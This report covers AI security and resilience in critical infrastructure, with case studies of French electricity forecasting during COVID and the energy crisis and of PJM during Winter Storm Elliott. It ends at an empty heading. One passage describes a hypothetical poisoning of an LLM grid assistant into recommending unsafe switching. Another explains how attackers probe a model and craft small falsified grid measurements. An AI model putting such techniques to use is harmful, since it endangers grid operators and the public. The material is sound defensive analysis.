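# Security, safety and resilience of AI in critical infrastructure

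## What AI does in critical infrastructure, and the two kinds of threat

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. US agencies count sixteen sectors, including dams, food and financial services, while the European Union defines it by function. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) summarises the EU approach as including any physical or virtual asset essential to health, safety, security or economic well-being.

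These systems depend on one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one possible chain of failures. A microwave link fails, and a power company's control centre loses its readings. A large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads across the grid and causes a blackout that stops water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

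Engineers have used statistical models in critical infrastructure for many years. Utilities now also use machine learning to forecast demand, flag faults and suggest actions. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note for NIST, Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect operators to rely increasingly on AI. AI systems in these roles can fail because someone attacks them or because conditions no longer match their training data.

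### Sensors, controllers and control rooms

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A fault in OT may have physical effects, such as an overflowing tank, whereas a fault in office IT, which handles information, may delay the payroll.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want, and computes a command for an actuator, here the inlet valve. The valve opens, the level rises, and the next reading reflects the change. NIST calls this a closed loop. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the result, like a pump on a timer, and in manual mode people do everything. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC),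 a small industrial computer that operates pumps, valves and switches. Its loop may repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes.

A PLC controls one tank or one pump. A company with sites across a region also needs a central view, which supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) provides. A server in the control centre polls the field sites, every five seconds or every minute in NIST's example, and displays the readings on operators' screens. Operators can also send new set points to the sites. A railway can use the same arrangement to stop a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

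OT used to be isolated, with its own protocols and specialised hardware. Companies then wanted business data and remote access, so they connected plants to corporate networks and bought standard computers and operating systems, which removed much of that isolation. AI reduces it further, because a model needs a steady supply of plant data and often runs outside the plant.

### Where AI sits

Engineers describe a plant's layout with the Purdue model, which groups equipment into levels from the physical process up to head office. The AI examples below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies.

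| Purdue level | What is there | An example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings supply the training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small pre-trained model inside a PLC detects abnormal behaviour on one process |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA servers and operators' screens | A model scans SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
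| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | A model predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | A language model helps with business workflows, possibly using data exported from the plant |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3, and language models dominate levels 4 and 5. One plausible reason is that a control loop needs its answer within a fixed time, and AI systems may miss that deadline.

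The harm a wrong output can do depends less on the level than on whether the output goes to a person or a machine. A maintenance model with read-only access to plant data can only advise. If it is wrong, the company may replace a generator part too early, or miss a failure that an inspection might still catch. A model that adjusts a controller's logic acts on equipment directly. CISA calls the first kind passive and the second active, and urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

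An AI system that only gives advice can still contribute to unsafe actions. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical transmission company whose language-model assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator who is short of time and swamped with alerts carries it out because it looks like normal procedure. Limiting AI to an advisory role therefore protects the system only if the operator has enough time and independent information to refuse bad advice.

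### Four words and their rival definitions

Safety, as plant engineers and CISA use the word, is freedom from physical harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Writers on AI often define it differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) limits safety to unintended harm and assigns intentional threats to security. If an intruder opened a dam's gates and flooded a village, the dam's engineers would call it a safety failure with a security cause, but under the paper's definition it would be only a security matter. The engineers' usage suits infrastructure better because the physical harm is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

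Security is the protection of systems and data against deliberate interference. Specialists divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In operational technology (OT), they usually rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three. Official usage does not always limit security to deliberate interference. NIST's guide to OT security counts natural disasters and honest human error as threats, alongside hostile governments and disgruntled employees.

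Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing while its inputs or surroundings are disturbed. Definitions differ on how much disturbance the system must withstand. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, defines robustness as steady performance "under a variety of circumstances". The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by the software-architecture site arc42, requires correct function "under any circumstances", which no test could confirm. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, a reference for systems engineers, reproduces a 2010 definition that is easier to work with: correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. A claim of robustness is of little use unless it specifies the disturbance and its size.

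Resilience is a system's ability to prepare for a disturbance, adapt to it and recover. NIST's online glossary lists ten definitions, some of them nearly identical. One, from a US presidential directive, covers deliberate attacks, accidents and natural events. Another covers only the ability to operate under attack and recover afterwards, so a utility could meet it without rehearsing for an ice storm. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026) also includes the ability to avoid adversity. NIST's AI framework treats resilience as part of security, but describes it as a return to normal function after any unexpected adverse event.

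The distinction between robustness and resilience is the more useful one for AI. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) score both for an AI assistant to grid operators in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They associate robustness with maintaining performance under a disturbance and resilience with recovering it. A demand forecast that barely changes when one sensor fails is robust. If a flood then destroys the server running it and staff have no other way to plan the day's generation, the utility is not resilient.

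### Attack and change

An AI system can be attacked in several ways. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output. The model stays intact, and the error ends when the altered input does. Poisoning corrupts the data that engineers use to train or retrain the model, so the fault becomes part of the model and can lie dormant for months. Ordinary intrusion requires no knowledge of AI. Someone with a stolen password may change alarm thresholds, send false readings to the operators' screens, or switch the model off.

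Non-malicious changes are much more common than attacks. They can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. When this difference builds up over time, it is called drift. Climate change brings heat and storms that are missing from the historical record. In an economic crisis, factories cut production and households use less power, often within weeks. Sensor readings creep up or down as the sensors age. Plant engineers may alter a process and forget that a model depends on it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* traces the problem to the design of AI systems, which typically handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, while infrastructure also faces cascading failures and surprises beyond all earlier modelling.

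Unlike a heatwave, an attacker searches for a model's weak spot and tries something else when the first attempt fails. But an attacker needs access, whereas a heatwave affects every utility in the region on the same afternoon without any.

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks can look alike from the control room. An operator who sees a strange reading cannot tell from the reading alone whether ice has damaged the sensor or somebody has forged the value. Developers mostly demonstrate AI control of power grids in simulation. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) warns that in a real emergency, an AI agent may receive manipulated, delayed or incomplete inputs and issue unsafe actions.

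The malicious threats described above are attacks on AI. Attackers also use AI, and they can use it against any target, including a twenty-year-old PLC that runs no machine learning. *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, from the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, reports both concerns from US National Security Agency guidance of October 2026. Organisations that build AI into OT give intruders new points of attack, and adversaries separately use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. A utility that removed every AI model from its plant would therefore still be exposed to AI-assisted attacks.

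### Three kinds of loss

A few definitions make the difference between change and attack precise. Let *f* be the model, *x* its inputs and *y* the true value it should produce. The loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how wrong the output is, for instance as the squared difference between forecast and actual demand. *P* is the distribution of situations in the training data.

The expected loss on the training distribution is the average over those situations:

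$$R_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Training makes this number small. If the world shifts to a different distribution *Q*, the loss that counts is

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

and a small first number does not guarantee a small second one. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a forecast has a loss of 1 on normal days and 50 on days of extreme cold. If cold days make up 1% of the training data, the average loss is 0.99 + 0.50, or about 1.5, and the model looks fine. In a winter where they make up 20%, the average is 0.8 + 10, or 10.8. The model is exactly the same in both cases.

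For an attacker who can disturb each input by at most *e*, the relevant number is the worst-case loss within that bound:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le e}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the set of changes to the inputs. The average still runs over ordinary situations, but within each one the attacker picks the most damaging change available. The result can never be lower than the training loss, because making no change is one of the options. It holds only for the chosen bound *e*, so it gives no assurance about an attacker who can exceed that bound. The formula does not cover poisoning, which alters *f* itself.

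### A hundred inputs

Consider the simplest possible model, one that adds up 100 inputs with a weight of 1 each:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100}$$

An AI model might forecast tomorrow's electricity demand by adding up today's demand at 100 substations, where each reading may be off by about *e*, say one megawatt.

If the errors are random and independent, some readings are too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels. The variances of the errors add up to 100*e*², so the typical error of the forecast is the square root, 10*e*, or about ten megawatts.

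An attacker who can alter the same readings by the same amount pushes them all upwards, so the errors add up and the forecast is off by 100*e*, a hundred megawatts, although no single reading looks worse than before. If the weights are unequal, the attacker raises inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. The resulting error is larger than the one from random errors by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching 10 with 100 inputs and 100 with 10,000.

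A shift has a different effect. Suppose 30 of the sensors are of the same make and have aged until each reads *e* too high. The output then has a bias of 30*e*. Averaging 100 successive readings would reduce the random error from 10*e* to about *e*, but the bias would stay at 30*e* however many readings the operator averaged.

This is why testing a model against random noise is weak evidence of how it will perform under attack. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin for each of the 100 inputs to decide whether to move it up or down by *e*, runs the model, and repeats this 10,000 times. The largest error will probably be about 40*e*. An error of the full 100*e* would require all 100 coins to land the same way, and the chance of that on any one run is roughly one in 600 billion billion billion. More testing of this sort barely helps, because it samples typical disturbances and an attacker would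 choose an atypical one.

Close to any given input, a neural network usually behaves roughly like a weighted sum. An attacker can estimate the weights from outside the model and use them to work out which small changes to the input would do the most harm. Tjhay and colleagues do this on a simulated power grid. They nudge each measurement slightly up and down, record how the model's output responds, and then shift every measurement in whichever direction does harm. They keep every change within 10% of the true value. Earlier researchers reported that the grid's own consistency checks cannot detect changes within this margin.

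The example overstates the attacker's power by assuming access to all 100 readings. Somebody who controls only ten of them, under the same limit, achieves 10*e*, which is no more than ordinary noise produces. The example also understates the effect of noise, because real errors are seldom independent. A cold front moves every substation's demand in the same direction, and a faulty software update can skew every meter of one brand, so accidental errors can produce part of the effect of an attack.

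An engineer who has bounded the worst case for input errors within *e* has also covered the 30 ageing sensors, because their errors fall within that limit. But if demand across the region starts growing by 5% a day during a cold spell, the forecast will be about 5% too low even though every reading is correct. The bound on the inputs does not protect against this, because the relation between today's demand and tomorrow's has changed.

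## French electricity demand forecasts in the lockdown and the energy crisis

Electricity is expensive to store, so a grid's power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Large stations can take hours to start, so their owners need demand forecasts to decide, a day or more ahead, which ones to run. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) explain in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* that French suppliers mostly want a forecast for the next day, because it affects the spot market. RTE, the company that runs the national transmission grid, also needs forecasts for the next few minutes and hours so that it can correct imbalances.

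According to *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), a demand forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can leave the grid short of power. Forecasting too much demand usually only wastes fuel and money. The forecasts were too high in both French crises below.

### A model that adds up curves

EDF, France's main electricity company, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM works out a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together:

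$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_{t,j}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *y* is demand at time *t*, β₀ is a constant, *x* with the index *j* is the value of input *j*, and ε is the remaining error. Each *f* is a curve made of short, smooth pieces. The fitting procedure finds the curves that best match past demand, with a penalty for sharp bends because these tend to follow noise. In an invented example, the forecast for a cold Sunday in January might start at 55 gigawatts (GW), add 12 for the temperature and 3 for the time of year, and subtract 8 because it is a Sunday, giving 62 GW. An engineer can plot each curve to check whether it makes sense.

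In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), who all worked in EDF's research department, fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day, to French data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs included the day of the week, the time of year, a long-term trend and several forms of temperature. Some of these were running averages, because buildings cool slowly and the third cold day in a row needs more heating than the first. The models also used demand from the previous day and from a week earlier. The weight on the previous day's demand depended on the day of the week, since Monday follows a quiet Sunday while Wednesday follows a busy Tuesday.

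### March 2020

The French lockdown began at midday on Tuesday 17 March 2020, but electricity demand had already changed on Monday. Offices, shops and factories closed, demand fell, and the daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble a Saturday's.

Obst and colleagues measured the GAM's error as a percentage of actual demand, averaged over all half-hours. The error was 1.39% from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 4.83% from 16 March to 15 April, and 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June. Over the same periods, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, rose from 1,085 megawatts (MW) to 2,961 MW and then fell to 1,753 MW. Staff had to correct the forecasts by hand.

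The last of the three periods is roughly half lockdown and half reopening. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, separated the two when they re-ran the episode with daily data. A GAM that was never updated had a root mean square error of 947 MW before the lockdown, 3,201 MW during it and 1,076 MW from 12 May 2020 to the middle of January 2021. Most of the increase in error therefore disappeared without an update once the lockdown ended.

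The model stayed wrong for weeks even though its inputs included the previous day's demand. This was because it had learned from seven years of data how demand changes from one day to the next, including a jump on Mondays that disappeared during the lockdown.

### Updating the weights with a Kalman filter

The first repair kept the curves and changed only how strongly each one counted. Obst and colleagues gave each curve a weight θ, which stretches or shrinks it, and left the shape alone. That reduced the problem to ten numbers, few enough to re-estimate from a handful of days. They assumed that demand is the weighted sum of the curves plus noise, and that the weights wander a little from one day to the next:

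$$y_t = \theta_t^\top f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t$$

The noise ε has variance σ², and *Q* describes how far the weights may wander in a day. Under these assumptions, a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 gives the best estimate of the weights after each new observation:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \frac{P_t f(x_t)}{f(x_t)^\top P_t f(x_t) + \sigma^2}\,\big(y_t - \hat\theta_t^\top f(x_t)\big)$$

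$$P_{t+1} = P_t - \frac{P_t f(x_t) f(x_t)^\top P_t}{f(x_t)^\top P_t f(x_t) + \sigma^2} + Q$$

The last bracket in the first line is the latest forecast error, and the fraction in front of it sets how much the weights change in response. That fraction depends mainly on *P*, the current uncertainty about the weights. If *P* is large compared with the noise, the weights change a lot. The second line lowers *P* after each observation, then adds *Q* because the weights may have changed since.

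Suppose the model has one weight, the level of demand, which stands at 60 GW when actual demand drops to 50 GW and stays there. With *P* = 0.25, σ² = 1 and *Q* = 0.05, the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the next forecast is 58 GW. *P* then stays at 0.25, and each day closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The forecast is still 3.3 GW too high after five days and 1.1 GW too high after ten. If the engineers raise *P* to 4 on the day of the drop, the first update closes 80% of the gap, and the error falls to 1.1 GW after two days. But if demand was 50 GW for only one odd day and then returned to 60, the fast setting would forecast 52 GW for the next day and the slow setting 58.

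Obst and colleagues tried several settings for *Q*. Their static filter sets *Q* to zero, so it fits one constant set of weights to the whole history, and a few unusual weeks hardly change them. Its error in the first month of lockdown was 4.81%, practically the same as the plain GAM's. A dynamic filter, with *Q* chosen to suit the earlier data, reached 3.66%. They then added a break by making *Q* very large on the date of the lockdown alone, which reduced the error to 2.79% for the static filter and 2.73% for the dynamic one. This break, whose date people knew from the news, accounted for nearly all of the static filter's improvement over the plain GAM and almost half of the dynamic filter's.

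### Fine-tuning and the week's notice from Italy

The weights cannot alter the shape of a curve, but the second repair, fine-tuning, can, because it also adjusts all the coefficients inside the curves. Each day, Obst and colleagues started again from the pre-crisis coefficients and adjusted them in 50 to 100 small steps to reduce the error on the lockdown days so far. Stopping after so few steps keeps the result close to the old model, which matters when there are only a few days to learn from. The error in the first month was 2.78%.

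Nearly all the change was in the coefficients for past demand. The weight on Sunday's demand in Monday's forecast dropped sharply, and the weight on Friday's demand in Saturday's forecast rose. This supports the explanation that the old model misrepresented how each day's demand depends on the previous day's.

Both repairs need lockdown data, which France did not have on the first morning of its lockdown. Italy had locked down a week earlier, on 9 March. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on data from 28 February to 15 March, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied those changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added the results to the French coefficients. Over 16 and 17 March, this transfer had a root mean square error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the plain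 GAM. In the second month, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the transfer, left uncorrected, became less accurate than making no adjustment.

| Average percentage error | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, unchanged | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
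| Static filter with a break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Correction from Italy only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Correction from Italy, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Weighted average of twelve forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The last row comes from an algorithm that averages twelve forecasts, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. One of the twelve was a crude forecast from the old GAM, run as if every day were a Saturday. Alone, it had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the old GAM's, but including it reduced the average's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It helped because it was too low. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest members, so if all of them are too high, the average is too high.

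Obst and colleagues used recorded temperatures, but an operator would have had only a weather forecast, so the errors of every method in the table would have been somewhat larger in practice.

### The winter of 2022 to 2023

The second shock was the energy crisis, which involved no closures. Energy prices rose from the summer of 2021, the war in Ukraine cut gas supplies, and many French nuclear plants were out of service. In October 2022 the European Union adopted a binding target to cut electricity use in peak hours by 5%. The French government asked for a voluntary 10% cut in energy use over two years.

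In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) fitted a generalized additive model to French demand from 2014 to the end of 2017, using temperature and the time of year. They used the model to estimate what demand would have been afterwards if habits had stayed the same, and subtracted this estimate from actual demand. They then used an algorithm to find the dates when the average difference changed most. The two largest changes between 2018 and March 2023 began on 15 March 2020 and 10 October 2022. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the estimate.

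RTE's own estimate for the winter was about 9%. The higher figure compares demand with the habits of 2014 to 2017, so it also counts any slower decline between then and the crisis. In *Réactualisation des perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'automne et l'hiver 2022-2023* (2023), RTE attributed the fall to every sector of the economy and found that lower industrial output did not explain most of it. RTE could not separate voluntary savings from those forced by costs. Households, however, had cut their use considerably since the end of the summer, during a period when electricity prices had not risen.

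The energy crisis disrupted forecasting much as the lockdown had. Doumèche and colleagues tested a range of models on data from September 2022 to February 2023. A generalized additive model (GAM) without updates had an error of 3.5%. Excluding holidays, its percentage error was 87% higher than in the winter of 2019 to 2020. A dynamic Kalman filter reduced the error to 1.9%, and a weighted combination of forecasts reduced it to 1.8%.

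The researchers then tested whether better data could improve the forecasts where better updating had not. Orange, a mobile operator with 30 to 40% of the French market, supplied counts of people in 101 areas covering mainland France. The paper's "work index" is the total number of people who had not spent the night in an area but had been there by day more than five times in the past fifteen days. Most of them are presumably commuters. The index rises and falls with the number of people at work, including on days when offices are half empty for reasons that calendar data don't show. The researchers ranked it as more important than calendar information.

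Adding the phone data reduced the error of the plain GAM from 3.5% to 3.3%, of the dynamic filter from 1.9% to 1.7%, and of the best combination from 1.8% to 1.6%. The root mean square error of that combination fell from 1.4 to 1.16 GW. These gains are much smaller than the gain from updating the weights. They are also a best case, because Orange would need a few days to clean and adjust the counts, and the researchers did not test how much of the benefit would remain after that delay.

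A later paper, *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025), reached a 1.5% error on the same winter without phone data. Its static model overestimated demand throughout the savings period, and daily updating removed most of that bias. The researchers chose how quickly the model should adapt by tuning it on April and May 2020, when demand departed from its usual pattern, instead of on the months just before the test, as is usual. A utility that has never been through a crisis has no such period to tune on.

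Unlike the drop in demand during the lockdown, the drop during the energy crisis did not reverse. In RTE's figures, French consumption in 2023 was still 6.8% below its 2014 to 2019 average, and lower than in 2020. The financial crisis had reduced consumption by only 1.5% between 2008 and 2009. In the first weeks of either the lockdown or the energy crisis, a forecaster could not have told from the demand data whether the drop would last.

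### How much of the past to keep

An adaptive model has to give old data less weight than new data, and how much less depends on what happens next. Wang and colleagues measured this by correcting a set of forecasts with different lengths of memory. The best memory was nominally about 1,000 days before the lockdown, about 44 days during it, and more than 3,000 days afterwards. Because no single setting suited all three periods, their method runs sixteen memory lengths at once, alongside the original forecasts, and shifts weight to whichever have been performing well. It received no signal that a lockdown had begun, but its root mean square error during the lockdown was 1,086 MW, against 2,453 MW for a weighted average of the original forecasts alone.

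Giving a model information about the cause can work almost as well. Wang and colleagues also tested TabICL, a general-purpose model for making predictions from tables of data. Its error in the lockdown fell from 2,944 MW to 1,133 MW when they added an index of how strict the government's measures were. This method suits lockdowns because governments announce them. The energy savings of 2022 had no announced starting date, and Doumèche and colleagues identified 10 October only in hindsight.

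Detecting a break from the data alone takes time. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, built an alarm designed to go off falsely at most once every five years on average. On data from PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, it went off on 5 April 2020 and dated the start of the shift to 9 March, almost four weeks earlier. It detected a recovery that began on 2 June only on 22 June. A more sensitive alarm would be faster but would go off falsely more often. The forecasts had mostly adjusted on their own by the time the alarm went off, so it hardly improved their accuracy. Operators can instead use it to learn when demand changed and by how much. Applied to older data from New England, Nikseresht's method for dating breaks also finds one in September 2008, within days of the Lehman Brothers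 bankruptcy, though the timing does not prove that the financial crisis caused it.

The delay in adapting matters more when demand recovers. A model that has adapted to low demand will forecast too little when factories reopen, which can leave a grid short of power.

Forecast errors that persist from hour to hour also use up reserves faster than independent ones. Nikseresht calculated how much energy a pumped-storage plant, which stores electricity by pumping water uphill, must hold back to cover a day's forecast errors. Reserves planned as if each hour's error were independent broke the plant's energy limit on 36.7% of days in New England and 57.5% in PJM. Allowing for persistent errors reduced these figures to 4.1% and 8.5%.

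A model that adapts quickly follows recent data even when they are misleading. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) stop updating their Kalman filter on public holidays and on working days between two days off, because demand on those days is a poor guide to normal demand. This only handles exceptions that are in the calendar. If a winter storm lasted three days, or an attacker falsified recent demand readings, the filter would still adjust its weights to fit the data.

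Updating models still improves forecasts in calmer times. Drobac and colleagues forecast French demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. A GAM without updates had an error of 2.16%, compared with 1.85% for one updated with a Kalman filter and 1.66% for their own method, which also learns from the recent path of temperature and demand. Chronos-2, a large model pre-trained on many kinds of time series, had the largest error at 2.45%, but it had not been trained on French demand and received less calendar information than the others. These tests again used recorded temperatures. De Vilmarest and colleagues used real weather forecasts, and their adaptive GAM had a root mean square error of 1,004 MW for 2024 with the forecast from Météo-France, the national weather service. Averaging the results from three weather forecasts reduced this to 957 MW.

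### Demand from data centres

The lockdown and the energy crisis changed how existing customers used electricity, whereas data centres add new customers with different consumption patterns. Dominion Energy, a US utility, serves about 5 GW of data centres, or 15 to 20% of its demand, according to *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026). Outside the summer months, this load responds relatively little to temperature, the most important input in the French models. As data-centre load grows, a Kalman filter can raise the general level of the forecast, but only after each increase appears in the data.

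Data centres that train AI models can also change their consumption abruptly. *Deployment-Efficient Short-Term Load Forecasting in AI Data Centers via Sequence-to-Point Knowledge Distillation* (2026) attributes sudden changes in the power use of individual machines to computing jobs starting and stopping. A whole cluster of machines is easier to forecast, presumably because some of these changes offset each other.

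Planning several years ahead is harder still. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) points out that ordinary demand has a historical record, whereas planners do not yet know where future data centres will be or how they will connect to the grid. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) adds that growth depends on new chips, supply bottlenecks, competition between AI companies and government policy, none of which appears in a normal demand model. Several utilities may also count the same project if it is in more than one queue for a grid connection.

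Updating a model does not help it predict demand from a building that has not yet used any electricity. This is less of a problem for next-day forecasts, because the utility knows when it connects a new site. It could enter the connection date by hand, as Obst and colleagues did with the lockdown, but it would still have to guess how quickly the site will reach full load.

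## Grid demand forecasts in winter storms and under falsified data

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, covering thirteen states and Washington, D.C. Its forecasts failed in December 2022 because severe cold arrived on a holiday weekend, and the models' training data held no example of that combination. The French forecasts, by contrast, failed because customers had adopted new habits.

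### Eight models and the dispatchers' judgement

PJM's short-term forecasting system predicts demand for each hour of the next seven days in ten zones, and updates the forecast hourly (PJM, 2023). Four of its eight models are neural networks. One uses temperature, another uses an index that adjusts temperature for humidity or wind, and PJM set up the other two to cope with sudden changes in the weather. Two more models are pattern-matching programs that search for past days with similar weather. One of them gives a list of candidate days to the dispatcher, the engineer who balances supply and demand, to choose from. The last two models are weighted averages, one of outside vendors' forecasts and one of PJM's own.

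PJM's demand forecasts depend on weather forecasts, which it buys from three vendors and averages, giving more weight to whichever has been most accurate. At the time of the 2022 storm, PJM trained its models on three years of data.

Each day, support staff then compare the models with the expected weather, allow for each model's known biases, and agree on a final figure with the dispatchers. At least two days before a holiday, they also check how far the models missed on that holiday in earlier years and correct for any recurring error.

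PJM's day-ahead market matches offers from power plants with bids from the companies that supply customers, and does not use this forecast. After the market closes, PJM checks the outcome against its own forecast and orders more plants to run if it expects a shortage. A forecast that is too low therefore does harm mainly by leading PJM to order too few additional plants to run.

### Christmas 2022

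PJM's forecasters emailed the dispatchers on Monday 19 December 2022 to warn of a blizzard and extreme cold. Winter Storm Elliott reached the region that Friday. The temperature fell by 29°F (16°C) in twelve hours, the steepest drop in a decade, according to PJM figures in Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*.

On Thursday, forecasters and dispatchers raised their forecast of Friday's peak from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW. Demand reached 136,010 MW (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report*, 2023). The forecast was about 9,000 MW, or 6.6%, too low.

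The forecast for Saturday morning was worse. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, a talk at a workshop on weather and electricity markets, listed successive forecasts for 8:00 on 24 December, when demand was about 131,000 MW:

| Time of forecast | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5:45 | 119,745 | −8.62% |
| 23 December, 11:45 | 119,837 | −8.55% |
| 23 December, 17:45 | 120,177 | −8.29% |
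| 23 December, 23:45 | 126,155 | −3.73% |
| 24 December, 5:45 | 129,244 | −1.37% |

The forecast for Saturday barely changed during Friday, even though Friday's demand rose far above expectations. PJM's account partly explains why. When the team prepared the Saturday forecast, Friday's demand was still below forecast, and the team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so on Saturday too. A self-updating model like the French Kalman filter could have made the same mistake.

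The models' training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and PJM found that it included no comparable cold. The most recent of PJM's ten highest winter peaks, as listed by Sotkiewicz, was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training data began. The search for similar days also had few recent examples to use, since Christmas Eve had not fallen on a Saturday since 2016. The staff's corrections probably made the forecast worse. PJM had tended to forecast too much holiday demand in earlier years and had changed its procedures to counter this, which would push a holiday forecast down. PJM also checked whether a shift to electric heating had changed how demand responds to cold and found no sign that it had, which points to a gap in the data rather than gradual drift.

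Sotkiewicz argued that PJM should have relied on past days with similar weather, regardless of the calendar. Demand on 30 January 2014, a comparably cold day, peaked at 136,437 MW, within 500 MW of the peak on 23 December 2022. This is a strong point, although the right past day is easier to pick in hindsight. A longer training window would have included that day, but also years of data from before much of today's rooftop solar and many data centres. His evidence from natural gas prices, which rose from $7.63 to $59.08 overnight at one trading point, is weaker. Gas traders were reacting to a cold spell that PJM's forecasters already knew about, and the price in Chicago fell on the same day.

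### The power plants

PJM began Friday with about 158,000 MW of available capacity for an expected peak of 127,000 MW. By early afternoon, it was losing about 1,800 MW an hour as plants broke down or failed to start. Outages rose from 13,449 MW before dawn to 33,040 MW by early evening. At Saturday's morning peak, about 47,000 MW was unavailable, including plants that started late and hydroelectric storage that PJM had been unable to refill overnight. Forced outages reached 24% of the fleet, compared with a normal winter rate of 4.7%.

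Gas-fired plants accounted for about 70% of the outages. Most had mechanical trouble, often from freezing, and some could not get fuel. Before the winter, the owners of 99% of PJM's generating capacity had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. In 92% of the failures, PJM learned of the problem less than an hour ahead or only afterwards. Its dispatchers therefore had wrong information about supply as well as a wrong demand forecast.

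PJM avoided cutting off customers in its own region by using nearly every other emergency measure. It called on its fastest reserves five times in two days and borrowed up to 1,500 MW from a reserve pool shared with New York, New England and eastern Canada. It ordered plants to run above their normal maximum, which yielded 2,300 MW on Friday and 2,800 MW on Saturday. It asked the public to save electricity, and the US Department of Energy let plants exceed their pollution limits.

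PJM also called on businesses it pays to cut consumption on request. It expected a reduction of about 4,300 MW on Friday and got about 1,100 MW. On Saturday it expected 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW. At 7:30 on Saturday it warned transmission companies that it might have to cut off customers, but it never did.

PJM got part of its relief by cutting more than 45,000 megawatt-hours of exports on Saturday, which left less power for its neighbours. At the time, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and Duke Energy, to the south, were cutting off customers.

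### How much of this was the forecast's fault

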